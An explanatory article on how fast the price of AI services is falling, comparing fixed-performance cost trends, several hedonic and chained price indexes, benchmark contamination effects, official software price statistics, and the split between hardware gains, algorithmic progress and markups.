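The price in each row falls 10-fold a year, as in the fixed-performance studies. The first price rises 3-fold a year across rows, which is the pattern Ord describes. A customer who always wants the best agent pays more every year, while a customer with a fixed task pays less.

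Whether the rising launch price is a problem depends on the cost of the human labour that AI replaces, a point Denain credits to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If the tasks in the table would take a person 1, 3, 9 and 27 hours at $120 an hour, AI costs about 8% as much as a person at every launch, even though the launch price rises 27-fold in three years.

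Now suppose instead that launch prices rise 9-fold a year, while task lengths still triple. AI's launch cost relative to a person's triples every year, and by year 3 it is $7,290 against $3,240. Customers then have to wait for the price to come down:

waiting time in years = log(launch cost ÷ human cost) ÷ log(yearly fall in cost)

If prices fall 10-fold a year, the wait for year 3 is about four months. For o3, the price would have to fall from $350 an hour to $120, which would take about six months at Denain's faster rate of 10-fold a year and eight months at the slower rate of 5-fold.

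If the relative launch cost kept tripling, the lag would grow by about six months every year. The length of task that AI can do more cheaply than a person would still increase, but only about two-thirds as fast as METR's trend. Ord's claim that the lag increases and Denain's claim that every particular cost is temporary would then both be correct.

The answer therefore depends on two quantities, and neither is well known for long tasks. Estimates of the launch cost relative to human labour rest on charts like the one Ord used, which cover few models and use doubtful prices. Estimates of the rate of decline come mostly from benchmarks with short questions, and Denain suspects that benchmarks overstate how capable small models are in practice. He also expects that below some size, a model can't be a capable agent no matter how its developer trains it. If that limit is near, long agent tasks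 will get cheaper more slowly than exam questions have.

Tom's Hardware reports that in September 2026, mid-tier models delivered about 90% of the capability of the best ones for a sixth of the cost. It also reports that token use had grown more than 25-fold in a year. At that rate, total spending on tokens rises unless their average price falls by at least the same factor.

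## Price indexes for the whole market in AI services

A fixed-performance price tracks the cheapest model at a given score, but most customers buy other models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to hundreds of models. Open models there cost about 90% less than closed models with the same measured intelligence, but handled less than 30% of the tokens.

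To measure growth in AI output, economists have to divide total customer spending by a price index that represents all the models on sale. This requires a single capability scale that covers both a $30 flagship and a 10-cent budget model, and both a 2024 model tested on old benchmarks and a 2026 model tested on new ones. The measured fall in price depends heavily on how researchers build that scale.

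### One scale for hundreds of models

Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for text and code models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of web pages. The capability scale comes from 4,605 scores on 64 benchmarks. No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu borrowed a method from educational testing, where different students sit different exams:

log(s ÷ (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

Here s is the model's score as a proportion, θ is its capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. For GPQA Diamond, Zhu sets a to 1 and d to 0. A score of 50% corresponds to a capability of 0, 73% to 1, and 88% to 2. The gains of 23 and 15 points count as equal steps because each multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.7.

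Zhu links generations of models through ten "anchor" benchmarks. Each has at least ten scores from before July 2024 and at least ten from after, and still distinguishes between recent models.

Zhu then runs the time-dummy regression that statisticians use for computers and cloud services, with θ as the measure of quality. Each regression covers only 13 months because the price of extra capability changes quickly.

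### A fall that came from better models

From January 2025 to July 2026, a matched-model index of these prices fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs), and the hedonic index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs). The 95% confidence interval for the hedonic decline is wide, from 10% to 59% a year (0.11 to 0.89 in logs).

Zhu splits each monthly change in the hedonic index into two parts:

change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

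β is the price premium for capability. The average price of the models on sale rose 0.07 a year in logs, so an average listing became slightly more expensive. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, and at the going premium that was worth 0.58 a year. Subtracting 0.58 from 0.07 gives the fall of 0.51. All of the decline therefore comes from better models going on sale at similar prices.

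Better models don't arrive at a steady pace, so the index fell in steps. Three months account for about 63% of the total fall:

| Month | Change in log index | Share of total fall | New models that contributed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | −0.15 | 20% | DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini |
| May 2025 | −0.10 | 14% | GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4.1 mini |
| September 2025 | −0.23 | 29% | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini |

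Most of these are small, cheap versions of bigger models. The listings already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002 in each of the three months.

The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. Its seven monthly changes add up to a rise of 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28. The rate of 0.51 a year therefore averages a year of rapid decline with seven flat months, and Zhu warns against basing forecasts on it.

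The rate also depends on which months are included. Starting in February 2025 instead of January lowers it to 0.43. Adding August 2026 raises it to 0.73, which was the main result in the paper's first version. Zhu has since dropped August because its prices came from live web pages instead of archived ones. The 203 models with a price in both July and August had a median price change of zero, so the apparent fall came from the change of source.

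The main index may understate how fast prices fell for the models people use because, like the regressions on Intel's price list, it weights all listings equally. Zhu checked this for 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter in 2025. A hedonic index for these models fell 86% a year (1.94 in logs) without weights and 95% a year (3.07 in logs) when weighted by tokens. The main index fell at an annual rate of about 58% (0.88 in logs) in 2025.

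### Suspect benchmarks and the spacing of scores

If a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering the answers. Researchers call this contamination. One sign of it is that newer models do better on the benchmark than their other scores would predict.

Zhu planned to compare models released before and after each anchor's publication, but seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data. A weaker test, which compares models by year of release, flagged six of the nine anchors with enough data: MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, ARC and GPQA Diamond. Contamination would produce this pattern, but models from different years also differ in other ways. Developers reported 40% of the scores on the anchors, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks.

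The flag on GPQA Diamond also matters for the fixed-performance studies, which often use that benchmark. If a small, cheap model reaches a score threshold partly because it memorized answers, the measured price of that score falls faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is meant to test.

Zhu refitted the scale without the six suspect anchors. The new ranking of models was almost identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.998, but the rate of price decline fell by half or more under two of the three methods of handling errors in the capability estimates.

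| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly log fall, all ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty random draws per model, reflecting its uncertainty (Zhu's main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Move imprecise estimates towards the average of models that arrived in the same month | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

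The random draws do not depend on prices, which weakens the measured link between price and capability. This is why Zhu's main method gives the slowest fall in prices with all ten anchors, and why its estimate changes least when six of them are removed.

An index can change this much while the ranking stays the same because it uses the distances between models as well as their order. Suppose model A costs $1 and model B costs $2, and a month later model C goes on sale for $2. Two capability scales agree that C is the best and A is the worst:

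| | A | B | C | Price premium per unit of capability | What C would have cost a month earlier | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scale | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 times | $4.00 | 50% |
| Second scale | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1.41 times | $2.83 | 29% |

C is one unit better than B on both scales. But A and B are further apart on the second scale, so the same price difference between A and B implies a smaller premium per unit.

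Zhu's results follow this pattern. When the estimates are treated as exact, dropping the six anchors only slightly raises the measured improvement in the models on sale, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations. But the price premium for one standard deviation falls from about 2.7 times to 1.6 times, so the index falls more slowly. Stretching or shifting the whole scale evenly would not affect the index, because the premium would adjust to match.

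Without the suspect anchors, all three methods give a fall of about 30% a year. Their agreement doesn't establish that this rate is right, because the four remaining anchors account for only about a third of the anchor scores and so link old and new models less securely. The lower rates also can't confirm that the suspect benchmarks are contaminated, because the list of suspects comes from Zhu's own test.

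The scale passes some broader checks. Its correlation with Epoch AI's capability index is 0.93, though Zhu notes that almost any competent measure would do well on such tests. In a stricter check against question-by-question records from five benchmarks, agreement was as low as 0.10, for chess puzzles, which shows that a single number can't describe how good a model is at every task.

### The price of a completed task

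Zhu also tried to build an index of the price per task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The posted price is an average that counts three input tokens for every output token. The token counts date from July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month, so the index does not reflect any difference in a model's token use in 2025.

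Three versions of this index rose by 0.31, rose by 0.79 and fell by 0.48 a year in logs, and all three intervals include zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold yearly fall reported there. Zhu has withdrawn the per-task result in the paper's first version, so the claim that token use grew faster than token prices fell is no longer supported.

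### Chained tiers and real AI output

Korinek and McKelvey sort models into tiers by intelligence score and record the lowest input price in each tier on OpenRouter. They then average the monthly price changes across tiers and chain the averages into an index. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so its launch doesn't count as a price change. When a new model lowers the lowest price in an existing tier, the index counts the full drop, unlike a matched-model index.

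Korinek and McKelvey's index is in effect an average of many fixed-performance series, which helps explain why it falls 97% a year per token (94% after allowing for longer responses). The cheapest-model rule doesn't explain the whole gap between this rate and Zhu's 40%. In Zhu's data, the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median capability fell only 37% a year, and the lowest among those above the 75th percentile fell 57%. The source of the data probably matters more, since Zhu's token-weighted index for OpenRouter models fell 95% in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey's output estimates also end in 2025, before the flat months in Zhu's index.

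To turn the price index into a measure of output, they first estimate US spending on AI computing from data centers' electricity use and GPU rental rates. Spending rose about 2.4-fold a year, from $37 billion in 2023 to $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. They assume half of it pays for running models and half for training and research.

| | Growth before quality adjustment | Quality adjustment | Growth in real output |
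|---|---|---|---|
| Running models | 2.4-fold (spending) | 16-fold (falling price of answers) | about 39-fold a year |
| Training and research | 3.1-fold (computing capacity) | almost 3-fold (better algorithms) | about 9-fold a year |
| Total | | | about 24-fold a year |

The total growth of nearly 2,300% a year, or about 24-fold, is the arithmetic average of 39-fold and 9-fold growth. A geometric average would give about 19-fold. If only a quarter of spending went to running models, the arithmetic average would be about 16-fold. Growth remains large under all of these choices, but each changes the estimate by far more than the errors statisticians usually worry about.

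Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called AI GDP, which treats the AI industry as a separate country that imports electricity and labor and exports AI services. In current dollars, AI GDP grew from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. In 2023 dollars, it reached $31 trillion, more than the whole US economy produced in 2023. The figure is so large because prices fell very fast and the base year is fixed. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices, so the figure is a poor measure of what the services were worth to users.

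### The OECD index and a simpler ratio

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the OECD's own quality-adjusted price index, which uses data on the prices and performance of models from many providers. According to Zhu, the version covering all kinds of models fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 58% a year (0.88 in logs). An update in the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) covers only language models and reports a fall of nearly 80% from January 2024 to April 2026, or about 51% a year.

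The quality scores behind the index also depend on the scale chosen. For language models, the OECD uses a weighted average of benchmark results. For speech recognition, it uses 1 minus the share of words the model gets wrong. On this scale, cutting errors from 10% to 5% raises quality from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of under 6%, although a user would have half as many mistakes to fix.

In the preliminary draft *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method, dividing each model's price by its score on Epoch AI's capability index. Based on the launch prices of leading models from March 2023 to March 2026, the price per token fell 24.5% a year, and the price divided by the score fell 38.5% a year.

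Dividing a price by a capability score only makes sense if the scale has a meaningful zero, and Epoch AI's scale doesn't. Epoch AI sets it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which makes GPT-5 look 15% more capable. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, GPT-5 would look 67% more capable, and the capability-adjusted price would fall much more steeply. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because moving the zero doesn't change its result.

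Bontadini and colleagues also left out DeepSeek-R1, arguing that its very low price was a one-time shock from a new competitor. In Zhu's index, that model accounts for about a third of the fall in February 2025. Leaving out unusually cheap entrants makes the measured decline slower, because such entrants cause much of it.

| Index | What it covers | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | All listings, equal weights | January 2025 – July 2026 | 7% |
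| Bontadini and colleagues, price ÷ score | Launch prices of 19 leading models | March 2023 – March 2026 | 38.5% |
| Zhu, hedonic | All listings, equal weights | January 2025 – July 2026 | 40% (29% to 59% with other methods) |
| OECD, language models | Listed models, weighted benchmarks | January 2024 – April 2026 | 51% |
| OECD, all kinds of models | Same, weighted by assumed demand | March 2023 – January 2025 | 58% |
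| Zhu, hedonic, weighted by tokens | 56 models on OpenRouter | 2025 | 95% |
| Korinek and McKelvey, per token | Cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter | Up to 2025 | 97% |

The indexes that give the most weight to cheap, popular newcomers show the fastest price declines. In principle, weights based on what customers buy are the right ones for adjusting total spending, so the equal-weighted 40% is probably too low for 2025. But the only usage data in the table come from one marketplace, where customers can switch models unusually easily.

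### What customers buy as prices fall

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of intelligence at the level of the best 2023 models has fallen about 1,000-fold. The average price that customers pay per token has stayed roughly constant, which is possible because customers keep moving to better models. The study's 2026 journal version, which asator quotes in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, reports that the median token came from a model with an intelligence score of 0.30 in January 2025 and 0.44 by the end of the year.

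An average of prices paid would therefore show no decline, just as the average selling price of notebook computers showed none. How much the price of AI fell depends on how much the rise from 0.30 to 0.44 is worth.

Usage data suggest that greater model intelligence is worth a lot to some customers and little to others. Programmers mostly use models close to the best available, while people who use AI for role-play or translation mostly choose much weaker ones. When tokens are ranked by the intelligence of the model used, even the 90th percentile is well below the top. Demirer and colleagues conclude that for many uses, the gains from the best models don't seem to justify their prices.

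Customers who pay ten times as much for a closed model with the same benchmark score as an open one are probably paying for something the score leaves out, such as reliability or security, though habit could explain some of the preference. An index that follows the cheapest model in each tier treats the two models as equal, so it may overstate the fall in price for customers who don't consider them equal.

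Demirer and colleagues also estimated how much customers respond to price, using daily differences between companies that sell the same model. A 10% price cut raised usage by slightly more than 10%. At that rate, lower prices alone would barely raise total spending, at least in the short run. Much of the growth in spending must then come from new customers, new uses and better models.

### Software in official price statistics

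The Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the US consumer price index by matched models, with no quality adjustment. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff note (Barbarino, Diercks and Miran, 2026), explains why this used to work. When a new version of a program came out, sellers cut the price of the old one by roughly the value of the new features. Subscriptions provide no such price cut, because the product improves continuously and no old version stays on sale.

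The index for software and accessories fell about 5% a year for 25 years, but between November 2025 and March 2026 it rose at an annual rate of 73%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis uses the same index in its accounts, where software makes up only 1.2% of core consumer spending. Even so, the jump added about two-thirds of a percentage point to annualized core inflation.

Part of the rise came from hardware. The index includes flash drives, whose prices rose about 70% as data centers bought up memory chips. Removing them leaves a rise of 52%. Barbarino and colleagues suspect that some of the rest reflects AI features that subscriptions now include. They compared successive versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini on 117 benchmark results and found an average gain of 39% in four months. Not all of that gain reaches a spreadsheet user, so they tried two guesses about the share that does:

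| Share of the benchmark gain counted as better software | Annualized change in the index |
|---|---|
| None | +52% |
| A quarter | +22% |
| Half | +1% |
| All (the same formula, extended) | −25% |

The price data are the same in every row. Whether software became much more expensive or much cheaper depends on a share that nobody has measured. Average gains in benchmark scores are also an unreliable input. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a 100% gain and a rise from 80% to 90% as a 12.5% gain, although the second halves the errors.

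The Bureau of Economic Analysis has announced a new method for its software price index. According to Advisor Perspectives' *Small Improvements To Big Numbers* (2026), it planned to introduce the method in the data due on September 30, 2026, and to revise the previous five years. Employ America, a research group, expected this and two other changes to lower measured inflation overall.

If an agency applied the matched-model method to AI services, the error would be much larger than for ordinary software. In Zhu's main estimate, the method misses 86% of the fall in price, which would understate growth in real output by a factor of about 1.5 every year.

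### Whether benchmark gains count as output

Korinek and McKelvey defend their adjustment by comparing AI with semiconductors. For decades, chips became so much cheaper per unit of performance that the industry's share of GDP stayed modest while its real output grew enormously. Statisticians counted that growth, and later research found that they had understated it. On this view, a price index for AI should also hold capability constant, however extreme the result.

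Conversable Economist objects that a 2,000% rise in quality-adjusted output doesn't mean a 2,000% rise in value to users. Korinek and McKelvey accept much of this. They note that people use powerful models for simple jobs, and that models with impressive test scores are only starting to become broadly useful.

The disagreement is partly about which adjustment to use. Korinek and McKelvey treat all models in a tier as equivalent, so the whole price gap between an old model and a cheap new one counts as a fall in price. A hedonic index counts extra capability only at the premium the market charges for it, which is about 75% per standard deviation in Zhu's main estimate. If buyers stop caring about extra capability, the premium should shrink and the index should fall more slowly. In Zhu's data, the premium shrank by almost half between the first and last 13-month windows. But stronger competition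 among sellers could also shrink the premium, so this doesn't prove that buyers value capability less.

Neither method can measure how much a model's improvement at physics is worth to someone who uses it to translate menus. The premium is an average across customers, and the usage data show that customers want very different things. A separate index for each kind of use would handle this better, with programming prices adjusted by programming tests, for example. But it would require data on spending by use, which AI companies don't publish.

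The size of the effect on GDP is also disputed. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed into final goods, real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They present this as an upper bound and don't claim that official growth figures are off by nearly that much. Studies of computers and the internet found that similar measurement errors were real but too small to explain weak productivity growth. Korinek and McKelvey think AI could eventually be different because those technologies needed people to use them, whereas AI may replace people.

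Revising AI price indexes would have a limited effect on GDP for now, because businesses buy most AI services as inputs and GDP counts only final products. If statisticians decided that AI prices had fallen faster, the AI industry's real output would rise, but so would its customers' real inputs, and the two changes would cancel out. Total GDP would change only through AI services that consumers buy, that companies export, or that count as investment.

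## Separating cheaper hardware from better software

The cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year on average since 2023, while the computing that a dollar buys has grown about 1.49-fold a year. A forecaster who mistook the first rate for the fall in hardware prices would be wrong by a factor of almost nine after one year. Most of the fall comes from software that needs less arithmetic for the same result, and some comes from sellers accepting smaller profit margins.

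### The price of an answer as a product

The price of an answer of a given quality breaks down like this:

price per answer = operations per answer × hardware cost per operation × markup

The markup is the seller's price divided by its computing cost. Because the terms multiply, so do their changes:

fall in price = hardware gain × software gain × fall in markup

The hardware gain is the growth in price-performance. The software gain, which is algorithmic progress applied to running a model, is the reduction in the number of operations needed for an answer of the same quality.

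Suppose the price of an answer falls from 10 cents to 1 cent in a year. Over that year, the amount of computing a dollar buys rises 1.4-fold, and the seller goes from charging three times its cost to charging twice its cost, which lowers the price 1.5-fold. The number of operations per answer must then have fallen about 4.8-fold, because 1.4 × 1.5 × 4.8 is about 10.

Outsiders can observe the price and estimate the hardware gain, but AI companies rarely publish their margins or the number of operations they use. The software gain is therefore usually estimated as whatever remains after dividing out the other terms, so it includes any errors in them.

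It also includes savings for users that developers partly offset by spending more on training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that a developer can cut the computation needed to run a model about 10-fold by using 10 to 100 times as much computation to train it.

The split between hardware and software gains also depends on the unit used to measure hardware performance. When a model switches from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers, it does the same number of operations with half the bits. The saving counts as a hardware gain if the hardware series tracks FLOP/s at the lowest precision, but mostly as a software gain if the series tracks TPP, which multiplies speed by bits. Either choice works as long as the hardware and software terms use the same unit.

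### Counting operations in image recognition

Some researchers avoid the problem of unknown margins by counting the operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance, which doesn't require price data.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition model, as their baseline. They trained newer models until each one matched AlexNet's accuracy of 79.1% on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. A prediction counted as correct if the true label was among the model's five best guesses. For each model, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of images it had to process to reach that accuracy.

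The most efficient model of 2019 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had seven years earlier, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. If hardware efficiency had doubled every two years over that period, it would have improved 11-fold.

The 44-fold gain depends on details of the training runs. AlexNet was within a fraction of a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. A small change to the early training of the newer models often made them look 2 to 4 times as efficient.

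Hernandez and Brown also give an example of a dollar cost that combines several kinds of progress. In a public contest, competitors cut the cost of training a model to a higher ImageNet accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold fall. The computation needed for that accuracy had fallen only 10-fold in four years. The rest came from faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips' rated speed.

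Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, didn't retrain anything. They collected published results and fitted a model in which accuracy depends on computation, data and the year:

accuracy = S(C) × S(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × log(computation)

S converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. D has the same form as C, with the number of training images in place of computation. The estimates are 0.159 for α_year and 0.154 for α_compute, so one year of better algorithms helps as much as raising the natural log of computation by 0.159 ÷ 0.154, or about 1.03. Halving computation lowers its natural log by about 0.69. On these estimates, the computation needed for a fixed accuracy therefore halves every 0.69 ÷ 1.03 years, or about 8 months.

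Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on resampled data and found an average halving time of 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. That average corresponds to a 2.5-fold gain a year, and the interval to gains of about 1.4-fold to 8-fold.

They attribute part of the difference from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months to the choice of threshold. In a separate test they calculated the halving time at several levels of accuracy, this time counting only a model's single best guess:

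| Accuracy threshold | Halving time of the computation needed |
|---|---|
| 60% (slightly below AlexNet) | 7.7 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 88% (about the best models of the time) | 0.7 months |

The measured saving from better algorithms is larger for harder performance thresholds, because an old model can reach an easy threshold with a little more computation but may need vastly more to reach a hard one. The fall in fixed-performance prices also depends on the score chosen, and is fastest for scores that models have only just reached.

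### Language models and the regression problem

Anson Ho and colleagues produced the standard estimate for language models in 2024. According to Tadepalli, they compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year, usually rounded to threefold.

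Researchers who compare published models often use a regression like this one:

performance = β × log(resources) + β_year × year + error

The resources are the computation or data used in training. The rate of algorithmic progress is β_year ÷ β, the increase in log resources that would have improved performance as much as one year of better algorithms did.

The ratio is biased if the models that used the most resources also had unusually good or bad algorithms. For example, if developers with less efficient algorithms tended to compensate with more data, more data would seem to help less than it really does. The estimate of β would then be too low and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress too high.

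Parker Whitfill examines this bias in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). The bias can't arise in scaling experiments, because researchers train models of different sizes with the same algorithm. Whitfill compared a regression estimate of β with such experiments and tentatively concluded that regressions overstate the log rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. If that factor held for Ho and colleagues' estimate, the threefold yearly gain would shrink to about 12% a year.

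That correction is probably too large to apply in every case. Hernandez and Brown trained their models themselves and still found a gain of about 68% a year on an easy threshold. But the correction suggests that the interval around the threefold figure is too narrow, because it leaves out this source of error.

### Estimating the software gain from prices

*The Price of Progress* uses a regression to estimate that the cost of running a benchmark at a constant score falls 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It then divides that fall by the hardware gain to estimate the software gain.

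This step uses only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same model, so competition should keep prices close to costs and the markup roughly constant. With closed models, a price drop caused by a shrinking launch premium would look like a software gain.

For open models, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, the gain from software is 3.22-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The software gain on a set of competition mathematics problems is 3.28-fold a year.

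*The Price of Progress* makes a small error in this adjustment. It treats Epoch AI's finding that price-performance grew 30% a year as a 30% yearly fall in cost, which would be a 1.43-fold gain in price-performance. Dividing by 1.3 instead raises the software gain on GPQA Diamond to 3.5-fold. Dividing by 1.49, the faster rate for chips that companies have bought since 2023, lowers it to 3.1-fold, so the result is not very sensitive to the hardware rate.

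The estimate is much more sensitive to the choice of models. The 4.6-fold fall comes from 35 open models that were the best value at some point. Among all 72 open models, the cost of a fixed score fell only 1.2-fold a year, with an interval that includes no change. Adjusting that figure for hardware leaves no software gain. A forecaster can therefore use the threefold rate for a customer who always switches to the best deal, but not for the average open model.

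Including closed models raises the yearly fall in price to 5.3-fold on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold on the mathematics problems. Shrinking markups could explain the difference, but so could better algorithms at the companies that sell closed models. The intervals for open and closed models overlap, so the data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

Training and running a model may become more efficient at similar rates. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to run a model at AlexNet's accuracy halved about every 15 months, compared with 16 months for training. Tadepalli notes that the price-based estimate for open models is also close to Ho and colleagues' estimate for training.

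### Gains that appear only at large scale

The training studies report the software gain as a single multiplier. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the multiplier is the same for small and large training runs. (Some of the same researchers wrote *The Price of Progress*.)

They first removed improvements from a small modern language model, one or a few at a time, and measured how much extra computation it needed to reach the same performance. Most changes improved efficiency less than 2-fold. Together, all the changes they tested made the model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, so combining studies of individual improvements overstates the total. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test,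 the total gain was under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, at a range of sizes. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and fitted this curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × (computation)^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for Transformers, so Transformers benefit more from extra computation. To match a Transformer trained with computation C, an LSTM needs computation proportional to C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's therefore grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in C.

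| Training computation | Gain in efficiency over LSTMs | What the gain includes |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP | 7.9-fold | All the changes tested |
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | About 20-fold | All changes |
| Typical of 2017 | About 77-fold | The switch to Transformers |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP (typical of 2023) | About 3,360-fold | All changes |

Two changes account for 88% of the 2023 gain, measured in logs. The switch to Transformers contributed 352-fold, and the discovery that developers should increase training data as fast as model size contributed a further 3.7-fold. Both gains depend on scale. All other changes contributed about 2.6-fold over eleven years.

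These figures come from extrapolating experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured performance at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two changes remained the largest source of gains throughout, so that finding is more secure than the size of the gain.

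This finding affects anyone who multiplies computing growth by a separate rate of algorithmic progress. The computation used to train notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so some of the apparent algorithmic progress came from developers reaching the scale at which existing algorithms become more effective. A developer who trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP throughout the period got about a 20-fold gain from software, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware efficiency doubling every two years for ten years.

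There is also no single correct rate of progress when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that use only some of their parameters for each token. The series' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% each year. Its efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers stays constant at two times, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives two formulas for how algorithms and computation combine. The conventional one is capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training computation, so doubling A always doubles capability. An extreme alternative is capability = min(A, T) × T, in which better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T. If T stops growing, capability can't exceed T². The real relationship is probably somewhere in between, because a few of the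 measured gains don't depend on scale.

Tadepalli had to choose one software rate to estimate whether AI could speed up its own development with a fixed amount of computing. He pooled four estimates:

| Estimate | Log rate | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of open models (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.17 | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Training language models (Ho and colleagues) | 0.99 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
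| Training image models (Erdil and Besiroglu) | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Language models, gains that don't depend on scale (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.09 | 1.1-fold | 1/6 |
| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5-fold | |

Three of the four estimates are close together, but this is because they all assume that one multiplier applies at every scale. The weights are a judgment, and equal weights would give an average of 0.79, or 2.2-fold a year. Tadepalli found that uncertainty about this rate affected his conclusion more than all his other inputs combined.

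### Catching up with an existing model

The threefold rate for language models describes progress up to 2023 in pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training. A developer matching a capability that another company has already reached can often cut the computation needed much faster.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that were the best available at their release with later models that matched them using less training computation. The computation required fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The researchers had few data points and considered the method unreliable.

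A similar calculation for models released between 2023 and 2025 uses more data. For each score on Artificial Analysis's combined benchmark index, it tracks the least training computation that any model had used to reach that score. The median rate of decline is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards scores with more data is 57-fold.

For example, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher and took about a tenth of the computation to train.

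Catching up to the frontier should be faster than advancing it, because developers can train a small model on a larger one's answers and know that the goal is achievable. Newer models also use reasoning, which moves some computation from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B costs about as much per token as Qwen2.5-72B but writes much longer answers, so it is more expensive to run even though it was far cheaper to train.

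Other causes inflate the rate. Later developers have had more time to train for the benchmarks, and the first model to reach a score may have used more computation than necessary. Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less computation, a drop too large to come from a week of progress in algorithms.

Even so, a threefold rate probably understates catch-up progress, because it leaves out everything developers do after pretraining. Catch-up rates matter for predicting how soon a capability becomes cheap and widespread, but they are a poor guide to how much further a leading developer can get with a fixed amount of computing.

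### Hardware's share of the 13-fold fall

In logs, the 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a fixed score is 2.56. Hardware gains of 1.3-fold to 1.49-fold a year are 0.26 to 0.40, so they account for 10% to 16% of it. Adding the software gain for open models gives a rough account of the whole:

| Part | Yearly factor | Log rate | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.3 to 1.49 | 0.26 to 0.40 | 10% to 16% |
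| Software, from open models on GPQA Diamond | 3.22 | 1.17 | 46% |
| Remainder | 2.7 to 3.1 | 1.00 to 1.13 | 39% to 44% |

Shrinking markups can't explain a remainder this large for long, for the same reason they can't explain the whole fall. Much of the remainder probably reflects differences between the studies. The 13-fold average includes closed models and scores that models had only recently reached, and both tend to show faster falls.

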